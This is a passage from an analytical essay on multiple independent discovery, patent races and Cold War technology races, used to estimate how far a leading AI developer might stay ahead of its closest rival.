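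We can partly check this by looking at periods when scientists could not easily read each other's work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger which found that the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. The two groups were therefore increasingly working on different things instead of making the same discoveries in parallel.

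The Cold War lasted much longer. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But Soviet mathematics does not seem to have transformed American mathematics overall. Borjas and Doran found little change in the total number of papers or in how often they were cited. The Americans may have already found the most important results themselves, or those results may have reached them despite the Iron Curtain. To find out which, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never left the country and checking how many had an American equivalent.

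Even a high chance of eventual rediscovery would do little to reassure anyone worried about a dominant AI developer, because the rediscovery could take years. If the chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent a year, it takes between six and seven years for a second discovery to become more likely than not.

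## How chance and shared knowledge set the gap between first and second

A second discovery may come within months or take decades. The wait depends on how many teams are working on the problem, how they make progress, how much they know about each other's work, and luck. A simple model shows how much of the historical record luck alone could explain.

### A model of chance

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three and 19 have four or more. If the apples are scientific problems and the men are scientists who solve one each, about a quarter of the problems become multiples by chance, even though those problems were no more ready to be solved than the others.

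These numbers come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many independent opportunities and each has only a small chance of success. If a problem gets m independent successes on average, the probability that it gets exactly k is

P(k) = m^k e^(−m) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. In Price's example, m is 1.

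We can't list the discoveries that nobody made, so we calculate multiples as a share of problems solved at least once. The chance that a problem is solved at least once is 1 − e^(−m), and the chance that it is solved exactly once is m e^(−m). Single discoveries therefore make up m/(e^m − 1) of solved problems, and multiples make up the rest.

When the average number of successes per problem, m, is 0.05, about 2.5 per cent of solved problems are multiples. When m is 0.9, about 38 per cent are. These shares are close to the rates for protein projects and famous inventions respectively, so the model can produce both if famous inventions get about 18 times as many successes on average as protein projects. Lemley's "almost all" would require a much higher m, about 3.6 if it means 90 per cent of solved problems.

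A high rate of multiples doesn't show that inventions are inevitable. With m = 0.9, no one succeeds on 41 per cent of problems. The psychologist Simonton reports a similar conclusion from 1978 in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers. He found that discoveries are too improbable to avoid a large proportion of total failures, which makes scientific and technical progress largely indeterminate.

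The reverse inference works better. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that nobody will have solved a problem by some date, m is about 3, and 84 per cent of such problems that are solved by then will have more than one solver. Someone who is confident that advanced AI will exist by a given date because many teams are trying should therefore expect several of them to have it by that date. This doesn't follow if the confidence rests on one exceptionally strong team.

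### How well the model fits

Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples in detail. The breakdown usually quoted from Merton's 1961 paper is 179 doublets (discoveries with two independent makers), 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets and 17 larger groups. Price's 1,000 apples also happen to produce 264 multiples, so the two are easy to compare. The last column shows a different model, in which some problems are much more popular than others.

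| Independent makers | Merton's list | Price's model (m = 1) | Model with varying m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 185 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 55 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 or more | 11 | under 1 | 2 |

Price's model fits the small groups well and the largest ones badly. Simonton found that the Poisson distribution can predict almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in Ogburn and Thomas's. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because doublets make up two-thirds of Merton's list, so any model in which the counts fall quickly as groups get larger will predict most of the variation.

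The model with varying m assumes that most problems attract little interest and a few attract a lot (m follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.43). It fits the list slightly better than Price's model, but gives very different estimates for what the list leaves out. In Price's model, 37 per cent of problems remain unsolved, and 42 per cent of the solved ones are multiples. In the varying-m model, 70 per cent remain unsolved, and 30 per cent of the solved ones are multiples. So we can't tell from Merton's counts how common multiples are, even if chance explains them.

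In 1979, Simonton compared chance with two other explanations for multiples: individual genius, and the *zeitgeist* theory that discoveries happen when the time is ripe for them. Using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he examined how many people independently made each discovery, overall and within each discipline, and how a scientist's eminence related to taking part in multiples and to being first. Chance explained the data best, followed by the zeitgeist theory.

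The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that the successes are not independent, because scientists communicate and news of one success makes another less likely. This surely happens, but on its own it would make large groups rarer than in Price's model, and Merton's list has more of them. The excess is probably explained by some problems being more popular than others. Group sizes may be unable to settle the dispute anyway, because computer simulations in which scientists hear about each other's successes and failures, or in which the probability of success varies, give much the same distribution of group sizes as the simple model. The models differ in how many problems nobody solves.

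I think a more basic weakness is that the Poisson model assumes many teams, each with a small chance of success. A typical protein structure probably has one team with a good chance and hardly any rivals. If that team has a 90 per cent chance of success and a rival has a 3 per cent chance, about 3 per cent of the solved structures will be multiples and only about 10 per cent of all structures will remain unsolved. The Poisson model gives a similar rate of multiples only if about 95 per cent of structures remain unsolved, which is hard to believe.

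### From how often to how long

The Poisson model counts successes but doesn't say how far apart they are. Suppose that n teams are working on a problem and that each has the same constant arrival rate r. In other words, a team's chance of success in the next week is the same however long it has been working. After one team succeeds, n − 1 are left, and their rates add up. The average wait for the runner-up is therefore

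1 / ((n − 1) r)

If five teams each have r = 0.2 a year, each would need five years on average. Once one succeeds, the other four have a combined rate of 0.8 a year, so the runner-up arrives 15 months later on average. The gap varies a lot between races, with a 33 per cent chance that it is under six months (1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.33) and a 9 per cent chance that it is over three years.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for AI. It assumes that the teams are equally good and work independently, that their past work doesn't bring them closer to success, and that the others continue at the same rate after one succeeds.

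The gap between first and second depends heavily on the assumption that the teams are equal. Suppose instead that one team has a rate of 0.8 a year and the other four have 0.05 each. The combined rate is still 1 a year, so the first success still takes a year on average. But the strong team gets there first four times in five, and the weak teams then need another five years on average to produce a runner-up. So even in a field of five developers, only one might succeed for years.

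### Many small steps

A constant arrival rate best suits a problem that needs a single lucky insight. Many inventions are more like a long series of small tasks, and a team that has completed most of them is close to finishing the invention.

Suppose the same five-year project consists of 100 steps, each taking a random time that averages 18 days. A team's good luck on some steps mostly cancels its bad luck on others, so the standard deviation of the total, which measures how widely finishing times scatter around the average, falls from five years to six months. If five such teams start together, their finishing times are roughly normally distributed, and the expected gap between the first and second is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, or four months.

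The average project takes five years in both examples, but with five teams the expected gap between first and second is 15 months if success depends on one breakthrough and four months if it depends on 100 small steps. The size of a lead therefore depends partly on the lumpiness of AI progress, which AI Impacts proposed to study. Adding competitors also narrows the gap less when progress comes in small steps. Going from five teams to ten cuts it from 15 months to under seven in the breakthrough example, but only from four months to about three in the other.

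The four-month figure is also an illustration, because it assumes that the teams start at the same time, work at the same speed and have independent luck. Small differences in speed could easily matter more than luck. A team that takes 10 per cent longer over every step would finish a five-year project six months after its rival.

Some delays, such as waiting for faster chips, affect everyone, and they don't change the gap between first and second if they hold up every team equally. Uncertainty about when AI will reach some level is therefore different from uncertainty about the lead. Two forecasters could disagree by ten years about the date and both be right to expect the top two developers to reach it within a few months of each other.

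### The gaps on record

Merton's list is a rough check on these examples. According to the figures usually quoted from the 1961 paper, about 20 per cent of his multiples fell within a single year, while about 34 per cent took ten years or more. No constant arrival rate fits both figures, because if 20 per cent of the remaining second makers arrived each year, only about 11 per cent would take more than ten years (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The list probably mixes crowded problems, where a rival was close behind, with neglected ones that somebody happened to solve again much later.

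These figures count against the second premise of the argument about AI, that the runner-up is usually close in time. If the same intervals applied to the 38 per cent of famous inventions with multiple successes or near-successes, only about 8 per cent of all famous inventions would have had a second successful maker within a year. This estimate is crude because Merton mostly studied scientific discoveries, and inventors pursuing an obvious commercial reward may have been closer together in time.

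When many people make the same discovery, the time from first to last can make the race look slower than it was. At least six people discovered the periodic system of the elements over about seven years, but the average gap between one discoverer and the next was only about 17 months.

Another problem is that historians often have to date a discovery by its publication. Brooke describes Darwin and Wallace as nearly a photo-finish, and their papers on natural selection were read at the same meeting in 1858. But Darwin had worked out the idea long before without publishing it, and Merton recounts his complaint about losing his "priority of many years' standing". Freud recalled that when he had no rivals, his publications "could always lag far behind my knowledge". When the French psychologist Pierre Janet anticipated some of Josef Breuer's results, Freud used this to persuade the reluctant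 Breuer to publish early. The threat of a rival can therefore make two publication dates closer than the discoveries behind them. For the same reason, the release dates of two AI models may not show how far apart the developers were when they built them.

### Why lists favour short gaps

The true gaps are probably longer than the recorded ones, because a second team that would have taken a long time usually hears about the discovery and stops. In the earlier example of five teams, each with a constant success rate of 0.2 a year, if everyone learns of the first success after exactly one year and gives up, a runner-up appears in only 55 per cent of cases. The average gap in those cases, which are the only ones a historian could collect, is about five months. It would have been 15 months if every team had carried on.

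Arguments over priority also help historians find cases, and people are more likely to argue when the dates are close. Of the 36 multiples before 1700 that Merton and Barber examined, 92 per cent involved strenuous conflicts over priority. The share fell to 59 per cent in the second half of the 19th century and 33 per cent in the first half of the 20th. The older part of the list may therefore miss many multiples that nobody fought over. Simonton also concluded in 1978 that multiples may be greatly undercounted, especially those with few makers.

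A long gap also makes it harder to establish that the second maker worked independently. Merton discusses *cryptomnesia*, in which somebody forgets having come across an idea and later takes it for a new one. This happened to the physiologist Otto Loewi with an idea of his own. He woke in the night with the idea for an experiment that proved the chemical transmission of nerve impulses. Years later, a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea 18 years before that night. If Loewi could forget his own idea, other scientists can surely forget something they once read. A cautious historian would therefore leave out some genuine rediscoveries because the second maker had so many years to come across the first version.

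These biases didn't remove every long gap, since Merton's list includes many. But nobody knows how many are missing, so a short average gap in a list of multiples is weak evidence that a leader's nearest rival is close.

### Shared knowledge and isolation

When teams publish their work, a team that has fallen behind can catch up by reading. If all teams keep their methods secret, a team that needs 10 per cent longer than the leader for every step will fall six months behind over a five-year project. If the leader publishes each step after two months, the slower team need never be much further behind than two months plus the time it takes to understand and apply what it reads.

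Shared knowledge also influences which problems people work on, as the study of First World War science by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger suggests. Clancy explains that they translated the titles of scientific papers into English and used software to measure how similar their topics were. They compared each paper with the five most similar ones from each group of countries. Before the war, American papers were about as similar to the closest papers from the future Central Powers as to the closest ones from America. The topics began to diverge in 1914. The divergence stopped after the war but didn't fully reverse. Journals were getting through again, although relations remained cold and scientists from the two sides rarely met at conferences.

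If this generalises, secrecy can delay a rival and may also leave the leader with no one else working on the same thing. However, the war itself could have caused some of the divergence, because the two sides may have needed different research. Titles also show only what papers were about, so they can't rule out that two groups studying the same topic made the same discovery at different times.

Soviet and American mathematics were separated for decades. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov, who had been developing important results in probability since the 1930s, built a school at Moscow State University that attracted some of the best young mathematicians. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, quickly solved a famous problem posed by David Hilbert as a teenager in the 1950s, and went on to start the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians worked far less in these subfields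 than the size of their community would suggest. After the isolation ended, the share of their citations that went to Soviet papers rose sharply.

The lead in this case seems to have lasted because it depended on a few exceptional people and their students. The American community was large and had many excellent mathematicians, but that didn't guarantee a runner-up in every subfield. A secretive AI developer with an unusually productive research group might keep a lead for the same reason.

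Multiples could still occur across the Iron Curtain, though. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently proved that satisfiability, a problem about logical formulas, is NP-complete, which roughly means that a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for a huge range of other problems. Cook published in 1971 and Levin in 1973. People who can't read each other's recent work may still share decades of older work, which can be enough to lead them to the same result.

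Both studies concern scientists who were largely free to choose their own questions, whereas frontier AI developers openly pursue similar capabilities. Secrecy is therefore more likely to make the developers' methods differ than their goals. The gap between first and second also depends on what leaks and what rivals can copy from finished products.

### What news of a success does

Even if the first team hides its methods, rivals may learn that it has succeeded. They then know that the problem can be solved, which may justify spending more on it or abandoning a search for easier alternatives. In 1609, Galileo heard that someone in the Netherlands had built a device that made distant things look near. He soon built his own telescope, by his account without having seen one. A rival who gets hold of the product learns even more, as Hancock did from Goodyear's rubber.

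News can also make rivals give up, as Merton argued, especially if only one inventor can get the patent. Clancy describes evidence from a change in American patent rules. Since 2000, the US Patent Office has published most applications 18 months after filing. Before that, it kept them secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. Lück and colleagues compared applications from just before and just after the change. Earlier publication led to 5 to 15 per cent fewer later applications with claims that infringed on a pending one. Some inventors had evidently duplicated work because they didn't know about it. But most of the overlap remained, perhaps because the other inventors never searched the records or thought their own versions were different enough.

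Clancy also estimates that at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented over a later decade. He bases this on how often the Patent Office cites an earlier patent as a reason for blocking an application that the inventor then abandons. The figure leaves out anybody who found the earlier patent and decided not to try, so it doesn't measure how many people could have made the invention. It may also include people who weren't working independently because they had seen the invention and tried to adapt it.

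The two effects can cancel out. In the example of five teams with a constant rate of 0.2 a year, the four losers produce a runner-up after 15 months on average if the news doesn't affect them. If the news doubles their rate, the average wait falls to seven and a half months. If it makes two of them quit and leaves the others unchanged, the wait rises to 30 months. If two quit and the other two work twice as fast, the wait is again 15 months.

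Whether a runner-up quits depends largely on what it would gain by coming second. A mathematician who proves a known theorem again gains little, except perhaps reassurance that the proof is right. A company that builds an equally capable AI model a few months late can still sell it, and a government may want its own model because a rival has one. News of an AI breakthrough is therefore more likely to speed up a well-funded runner-up than to make it stop. A smaller developer might instead run out of money or investors, so the same news could bring the closest rival nearer to the leader while reducing the number of rivals further back.

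## Patent races

In a patent race, two or more firms work towards the same patentable invention, and the first to file or to invent gets the exclusive right to it. The runner-up has more reason to quit than in most other competitions, because the law may stop it from selling what it has built. Economists disagree about how large a lead makes the other firms give up. If a small lead is enough, even a close runner-up may soon drop out.

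### Whether a small lead ends the race

The simplest models of patent races, by Glenn Loury (1979), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) and Jennifer Reinganum (1981), assume that a firm's chance of success depends on the research it is doing now and not on what it did before, so no firm is ahead until one wins. Such models are *memoryless*, like the constant arrival rate in the earlier examples.

Suppose a patent is worth $100 million, and two firms each spend $5 million a month for a 10 per cent chance of making the invention that month. If a coin toss settles ties, another month of research is worth about $9.5 million to either firm, almost twice what it costs. The calculation is the same however long the race has lasted, so neither firm has a reason to quit. Firms in these models tend to spend more than is best for society, because part of each firm's gain comes from reducing the other's chance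 of winning.

Other early models removed luck and let progress accumulate. Suppose the invention takes ten steps, and each step takes a month and costs $5 million. Firm A has finished four steps and firm B three. If both continue, A will win in six months, and B will have spent another $30 million without winning. B should therefore quit immediately. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race Lead to More Follow-on Innovation?*, explain that in these models even an arbitrarily small head start makes otherwise identical rivals drop out, which nobody observes in the real world.

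B has a reason to stay if it might overtake A, and economists call such overtaking *leapfrogging*. Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors showed in 1983 that this can happen if the invention has several stages and luck affects how long each one takes. Suppose each of the ten steps now takes a random time, averaging a month. To win, B has to complete seven steps before A completes six, so it needs at least seven of the next 12 steps that either firm completes. If each step is equally likely to be A's or B's, B has a 39 per cent chance of winning. B would spend at most $30 million on average for a chance worth $39 million, so it should stay. But if A had only two steps left and B still had seven, B's chance would be under 4 per cent, and it should quit.

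Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed in 1985 that a trailing firm can also win without luck if it values the prize more than the leader does, is more patient, or makes progress more efficiently.

Patent race models in which progress accumulates fit AI training better than memoryless ones. A developer that finishes one model keeps its code, data, chips and experienced staff for the next, and it learns something even from a failed training run. A memoryless model would fit better if developers were searching for a single missing idea.

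However, an AI developer is less likely to quit than firm B, for two reasons. It often can't tell how far behind it is, because its rivals don't publish their internal progress. It also gains something by coming second. If second place were worth $40 million in the example without luck, B would continue, because its last seven steps would cost only $35 million. A small lead in AI is therefore unlikely to make a well-funded rival quit, although a large one might.

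### What priority disputes show

Until March 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first party to invent something, while most other countries gave it to the first to file. The US Patent Office therefore held proceedings called interferences to determine which rival applicant had invented first. Unless the parties settled or one conceded, a panel of three judges decided who had first had the idea and who had first made it work, typically based on dated laboratory notebooks and testimony from colleagues.

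Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Inventors filed around seven million US patent applications in those years, so there were about two decisions per 10,000 applications. *The prevalence of patent interferences in gene technology* reports a rate twice as high for 1998 to 2002, but still only four interferences per 10,000 applications.

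The judges found that one party had stolen the whole invention in only one of the 1,329 cases. But the rival inventors often shared more than published knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues found that rivals were 1.4 to 4 times as likely to live near each other as pairs of inventors who worked in the same field at the same time but did not claim the same invention.

Two companies in Irvine, California, that made artificial lenses for the eye both discovered that an electrical discharge made the lens bond better to the struts holding it in place. Larry Blake had the method working in August 1987, and a team at Allergan had it working by that December. Blake had been a consultant at Allergan until April, on a different project, and an Allergan employee testified that anyone could walk in and out of the building where the team did this work. The two successes were only four months apart, but Blake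 may well have picked up part of the idea at Allergan. Grace suggests that software projects stay close because ideas spread in the same way, as engineers talk and change employers.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Patent Races*, Cohen and Ishii (2005) studied a random sample of 624 interferences that the Patent Office declared between 1988 and 1994. They regard these cases as a small part of all patent races, because a race with a clear winner usually leads to no dispute.

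Their main finding about timing is that firms sometimes invent first and file second. A firm that filed second but won its case had presumably invented earlier and waited. Established firms seem to have done this more than newcomers. In the cases where the second filer was most likely to be established, a patent portfolio one standard deviation larger was associated with a 7 to 9 per cent higher chance of winning. The evidence is fairly weak, since the result is only marginally significant and portfolio size is a crude measure of whether a firm already sells a competing product. But the reasons for waiting are plausible. Waiting hides the invention from competitors, postpones legal costs, and saves the patent's limited term for the years when the product is on sale.

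An inventor who waits to file can also lose the patent. Ganguli and colleagues describe an inventor named Lutzker who had a working canapé maker in early 1976 but did not file until late 1980. By then a rival named Plet had also built one and had filed in March 1980. An appeals court upheld the decision to deny Lutzker the patent. The filing dates alone suggest that Plet was months ahead, but Lutzker had been about four years ahead.

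### Why another count is 500 times higher

Thompson and Kuhn looked for patent races in examiners' rejections. Examiners reject a claim as not new when an earlier document already describes exactly what the applicant is claiming. Thompson and Kuhn used software to find these rejections in more than four million official letters to applicants. They counted two applications as a race if an examiner had rejected claims in one because of the other and the applicants had filed within 18 months of each other. The earlier application was normally still secret when the later applicant filed, so the later applicant could not have read it.

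For instance, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way of detecting events in the heart in April 2005, and Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. Both companies got patents, but the examiner rejected some of Pacesetter's claims. The time limit excludes cases in which an inventor repeated old work rather than racing a rival. GoPro's founder, Nicholas Woodman, for example, lost many of his claims to a wrist harness for cameras because Daniel and Vicky Lyer had applied for a patent on a camera harness in 1980.

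By this measure, 10 to 11 per cent of patents were in a race. In 2005, the share was about 16 per cent in computing, 13 per cent in communications, 10 per cent in semiconductors and 5 per cent in biotechnology.

The overall rate is about 500 times the share of applications that led to an interference decision, for three main reasons. First, an interference was expensive. Legal fees typically exceeded $650,000, and Thompson and Kuhn noted in a 2019 talk that more than two-thirds of patents are worth less than that. Most applicants who had filed second gave up the disputed claims. Second, an interference required much closer timing. Ganguli and colleagues say two pending applications had to be no more than three months apart. Third, an interference usually involved much more overlap. On average, over three-quarters of a party's claims were in dispute, whereas Thompson and Kuhn counted a race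 if even one claim was rejected.

The two measures also give conflicting results about where races happen. Cohen and Ishii estimated that 5 per cent of biotechnology applications ended up in an interference, while the rate for computers was half the average. They saw this as evidence that firms race hardest where patents are strong. This fits Reinganum's theory, in which an additional rival makes each firm spend more if the winner can keep the gains, and less if it can't. Thompson and Kuhn found the opposite, and suggested that firms may avoid races where the winner's patent could shut them out.

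The cost of a dispute could explain much of the disagreement. A drug patent is often valuable enough to justify a $650,000 dispute, but a patent on one feature of a computer system seldom is. Interferences would then be common in biotechnology even if overlapping inventions were not. The two methods give nearly the same rate for biotechnology, about 5 per cent, which fits this explanation, though they cover different years. Computing may have more overlaps because its patents protect smaller steps, so many firms claim neighbouring pieces of the same technology.

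Thompson and Kuhn's figure is therefore the better guide to how often rivals' work overlaps, but it overstates how often they make the same invention. Two-thirds of the losers still got a patent, with narrower claims, so they had usually made something that the winner had not, although Thompson describes the races as firms "competing neck-and-neck for the same invention" (quoted in MIT Sloan, 2020). Some applications may also overlap only because two firms with different devices both claimed too much. Applicants often ask for broad claims and settle for less, and 72 per cent of all patents become narrower during examination.

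On the other hand, the method misses rivals who quit before filing and applicants who withdrew before their applications became public. The true rate of races could therefore be higher or lower than 10 per cent, depending on how similar two inventions must be to count as a race. The 10 per cent estimate falls between the 3 per cent of protein projects that lost a race and the 38 per cent of famous inventions with a second successful or nearly successful maker, but these studies count different things.

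The same gap in the data limits what the study can show about theories of patent races. Thompson and Kuhn take the many races that lasted until both firms filed as support for models in which a firm that falls behind keeps going. These races do show that a small lead doesn't always end a race. But the firms could not read each other's applications, so many may not have known they were behind, and a firm that knew and quit before filing would not be in the data.

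### What winners gain and what losers do next

Firms that win patent races may be better at research to begin with, so a simple comparison of winners and losers would exaggerate the value of winning. To address this, Thompson and Kuhn used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, in this case the moment when the rival files. They looked only at pairs of applications filed within six months of each other, where something as minor as a patent attorney's illness could decide who was first.

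The winning and losing firms in these pairs had similar revenues, assets and numbers of employees. The 100 firms with the most patents also won and lost in roughly the proportions that coin tosses would produce. Winning therefore probably explains most of the later differences. However, much of the data covers only pairs in which both firms got patents, which leaves out the losers that could salvage the least from their research. Thompson and Kuhn argue that this makes their estimates of the effect of winning too low.

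Losers abandoned 33 per cent of their applications, compared with 18 per cent for winners. When both firms got patents, the loser's took about eight months longer. Winners were also 11 per cent more likely to do follow-on research and did 14 per cent more of it. These figures are based on how often each firm's later patents cited the contested one, which is a rough measure because a firm can cite its own patent without building on it. But the wording of the later patents also supports this finding. Winners' later inventions stayed closer to the original, while losers seem to have moved into neighbouring areas to avoid the winner's claims.

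So winning one race gives a firm a modest advantage in the next round of work on the same technology. Winning had no detectable effect on the firm's total research spending or profits. Large firms take part in so many races that their wins and losses mostly cancel out. AI developers also compete on many capabilities at once, but their wins and losses would cancel out only if a lead in one capability did little to produce a lead in the others. If a model's better programming helps its developer improve everything else, a win in programming could matter far more than a typical patent.

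*Beyond the finish line* (Hong, 2024) used simultaneous patent applications and found that leading technology firms innovated more after losing a patent race than after winning one. Hong attributes this to pressure on managers to make up for a visible failure. The effect was stronger in companies with more short-term investors and in those whose chief executive had less protection from shareholders. An earlier version, *Innovation after Failure* (Hong, 2022), treated late simultaneous applications as failures due to chance and compared the change in losing firms with the change in other firms over the same period (a difference-in-differences design).

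Both results could be true, because Thompson and Kuhn found that winners did more work on the contested technology, while Hong looked at innovation across the firm. A loser could leave the contested area and innovate more elsewhere. Hong's result is harder to reconcile with Thompson and Kuhn's finding of no effect on firms' research spending, unless the losers got more innovation out of the same budget or the difference comes from which firms each study included.

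In AI, Hong's explanation applies best to large listed companies, whose managers have to answer to shareholders when a rival releases a better model. A state project or a company under its founder's control might react differently. And a loser that innovates more after the race doesn't necessarily catch up, since it may be inventing something else.

### Secrecy and computing power instead of patents

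A patent gives the winner a legal right for a limited time, but the winner must describe the invention publicly. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) found in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* that publication spreads substantial knowledge to other inventors and reduces overlap between their technologies. Lück and colleagues similarly found that earlier publication led to fewer infringing applications. A patent can therefore keep a rival from selling the same thing while helping it build something different.

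Secrecy has roughly the opposite effect of a patent. A rival that works out an AI developer's secret training method can generally use it, but it has to discover the method itself or learn it from a leak. Meanwhile, it may duplicate work that a published patent would have made unnecessary. This duplication could make independent inventions of the same method more common in AI than the patent record suggests. But the leader's advantage could also last longer, because the leader doesn't have to disclose its method after 18 months, as a patent applicant generally would.

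Firms with patents keep secrets too, so the contrast isn't absolute. Fadeev (2024) found that citations to a firm's patents come mainly from its business partners, and increasingly so since 2000. Fadeev argues that firms leave information out of their patents to keep it from competitors, and share trade secrets selectively with partners. The published record may therefore be a poor substitute for knowing the people who did the work, even in industries that patent heavily.

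Computing power also protects a lead, because a rival may know exactly how to train a better model and still be unable to afford the chips. The closest evidence from patent races is about money. *The Role of Financing Constraints in Patent Races*, which combines a model with data on American pharmaceutical patents from 1975 to 1999, finds that a firm is more likely to win if it starts with more cash and assets and its rivals start with less. Drug trials and AI training are both expensive, so a similar advantage is likely in AI, though drug companies did not depend on a scarce input like advanced chips.

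The even odds that Thompson and Kuhn observed are a poor guide to races between AI developers with very different resources, because their sample contains only rivals who filed within six months of each other. It excludes firms that were too poor or too far behind to do that.

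## How long past technology leaders stayed ahead

Races between states are a closer parallel to AI than patent races, because no patent stops the runner-up from using what it builds. Bostrom's estimate that leaders are typically a few months to a few years ahead comes from six such races. The estimate describes those six fairly, but he chose cases in which the runner-up was likely to be close.

### Bostrom's six races

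All six races were between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
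| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The six gaps average about 26 months, but three lasted four months or less and the other three lasted at least three years.

Some of the gaps also depend on which milestone is counted. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb. Bostrom instead counts the 1955 test, the first Soviet one in which fusion supplied most of the energy. His figure of one month for human spaceflight compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit with Alan Shepard's suborbital flight. John Glenn, the first American in orbit, flew ten months after Gagarin. For missiles, the choice of milestone also changes which country was first. Bostrom goes by deployment, which puts the United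 States first, but *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) dates the first successful test of the Soviet R-7 missile to August 1957, about 15 months before an American Atlas flew its full range. With these alternative dates, the average gap is still about two years, but the median falls from 20 months to about a year.

The six cases also overlap, so they amount to fewer than six independent examples. Four depended on large rockets, and versions of the R-7 launched both the first satellite and Gagarin.

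A bigger problem is that Bostrom picked technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important, which leaves out anything that only one of them managed to do. The United States landed people on the Moon in July 1969, the Soviet Union gave up after four failed launches of its own Moon rocket, and no other country has done it since. Adding this case, with a gap of 57 years so far, would raise the average from 26 months to about ten years, but the median only to 36 months. It is therefore reasonable to expect a gap of months or a few years when two rich, determined rivals pursue the same thing, but the six races don't show how often a leader has such a rival.

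Most other countries were far behind the two superpowers. France was the third country to launch a satellite, eight years after the first, and China was the third to send a person into space, 42 years after Gagarin. According to *Some examples of technology timelines*, 34 countries have tried to get a nuclear bomb, and only about a quarter have succeeded. If one superpower had dropped out, the other's lead would often have been much longer.

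Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer analogy to AI, because they need no new physical infrastructure. Public-key cryptography, for example, lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics discovered two of its main ideas in 1976 and 1978, but it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s. The British had a secret lead of several years, and there may be others that never came to light.

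### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* reports that the CIA had just named mid-1953 as the most probable date for the Soviet test, which would have given the United States a lead of about eight years instead of four. American intelligence had done better during the war, when it eventually concluded that Germany was far behind, according to War on the Rocks. But by then the United States had spent years racing against a German project that posed little threat.

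Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that Soviet scientists received the American design for a plutonium bomb from two separate spies and copied it for their first test. This design uses chemical explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction begins, and is much harder to get right than the simplest type of atomic bomb. A third spy, George Koval, supplied the specifications for the part that starts the chain reaction, according to a Russian defence ministry statement reported by Fortune (2023). The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project*, 2019). *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of stolen reports in the secret police's safes,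 covering reactors and uranium enrichment as well as bomb tests.

MiGFlug says historians credit the espionage with saving the Soviet Union one to two years. Without it, the American lead would have been five to six years, so spying shortened the lead by between a fifth and a third. That is a modest reduction for one of the most successful thefts in history. The Soviets had the design in 1945, but they still had to find uranium and build a reactor to turn it into plutonium, and their first production reactor didn't start up until 1948.

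A stolen AI model might save a rival more time, because it is a file the thief can use as soon as they have enough computing power to run it. One participant in Grace's reading group made a similar point against Bostrom, who argued that a rival could need many months to switch to the leader's approach even if it could watch the leader closely.

The Soviet bomb is also weak evidence for near-simultaneous invention because it was a copy, like Hancock's rubber. But Soviet physicists could probably have designed their own a few years later.

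### Why the monopoly did not become domination

For four years, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon in the world. It didn't use this monopoly to take over the world, or even to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. There are three main explanations.

One is that the United States had too few bombs. In April 1947, it probably had parts for only seven, none fully assembled, and its air force was still working out how to deliver them. In Grace's reading group, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly making more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might only have led Stalin to send his army across the rest of Europe.

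Another explanation is moral. According to CrimeReads, Truman said of atomic bombs in the spring of 1948, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever", speaking to the officials in charge of atomic energy. The idea of attacking the Soviet Union before it could threaten America was widespread after the war. But the historian Gian Gentile writes that it conflicted with a powerful American ideal of never striking first, so leaders who favoured it often expressed it cryptically.

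The third explanation is that the American government never wanted to rule the world. Truman expected the nuclear monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, but he seems to have had diplomatic influence in mind. He also failed to foresee how strongly Stalin would react to the bombing of Japan.

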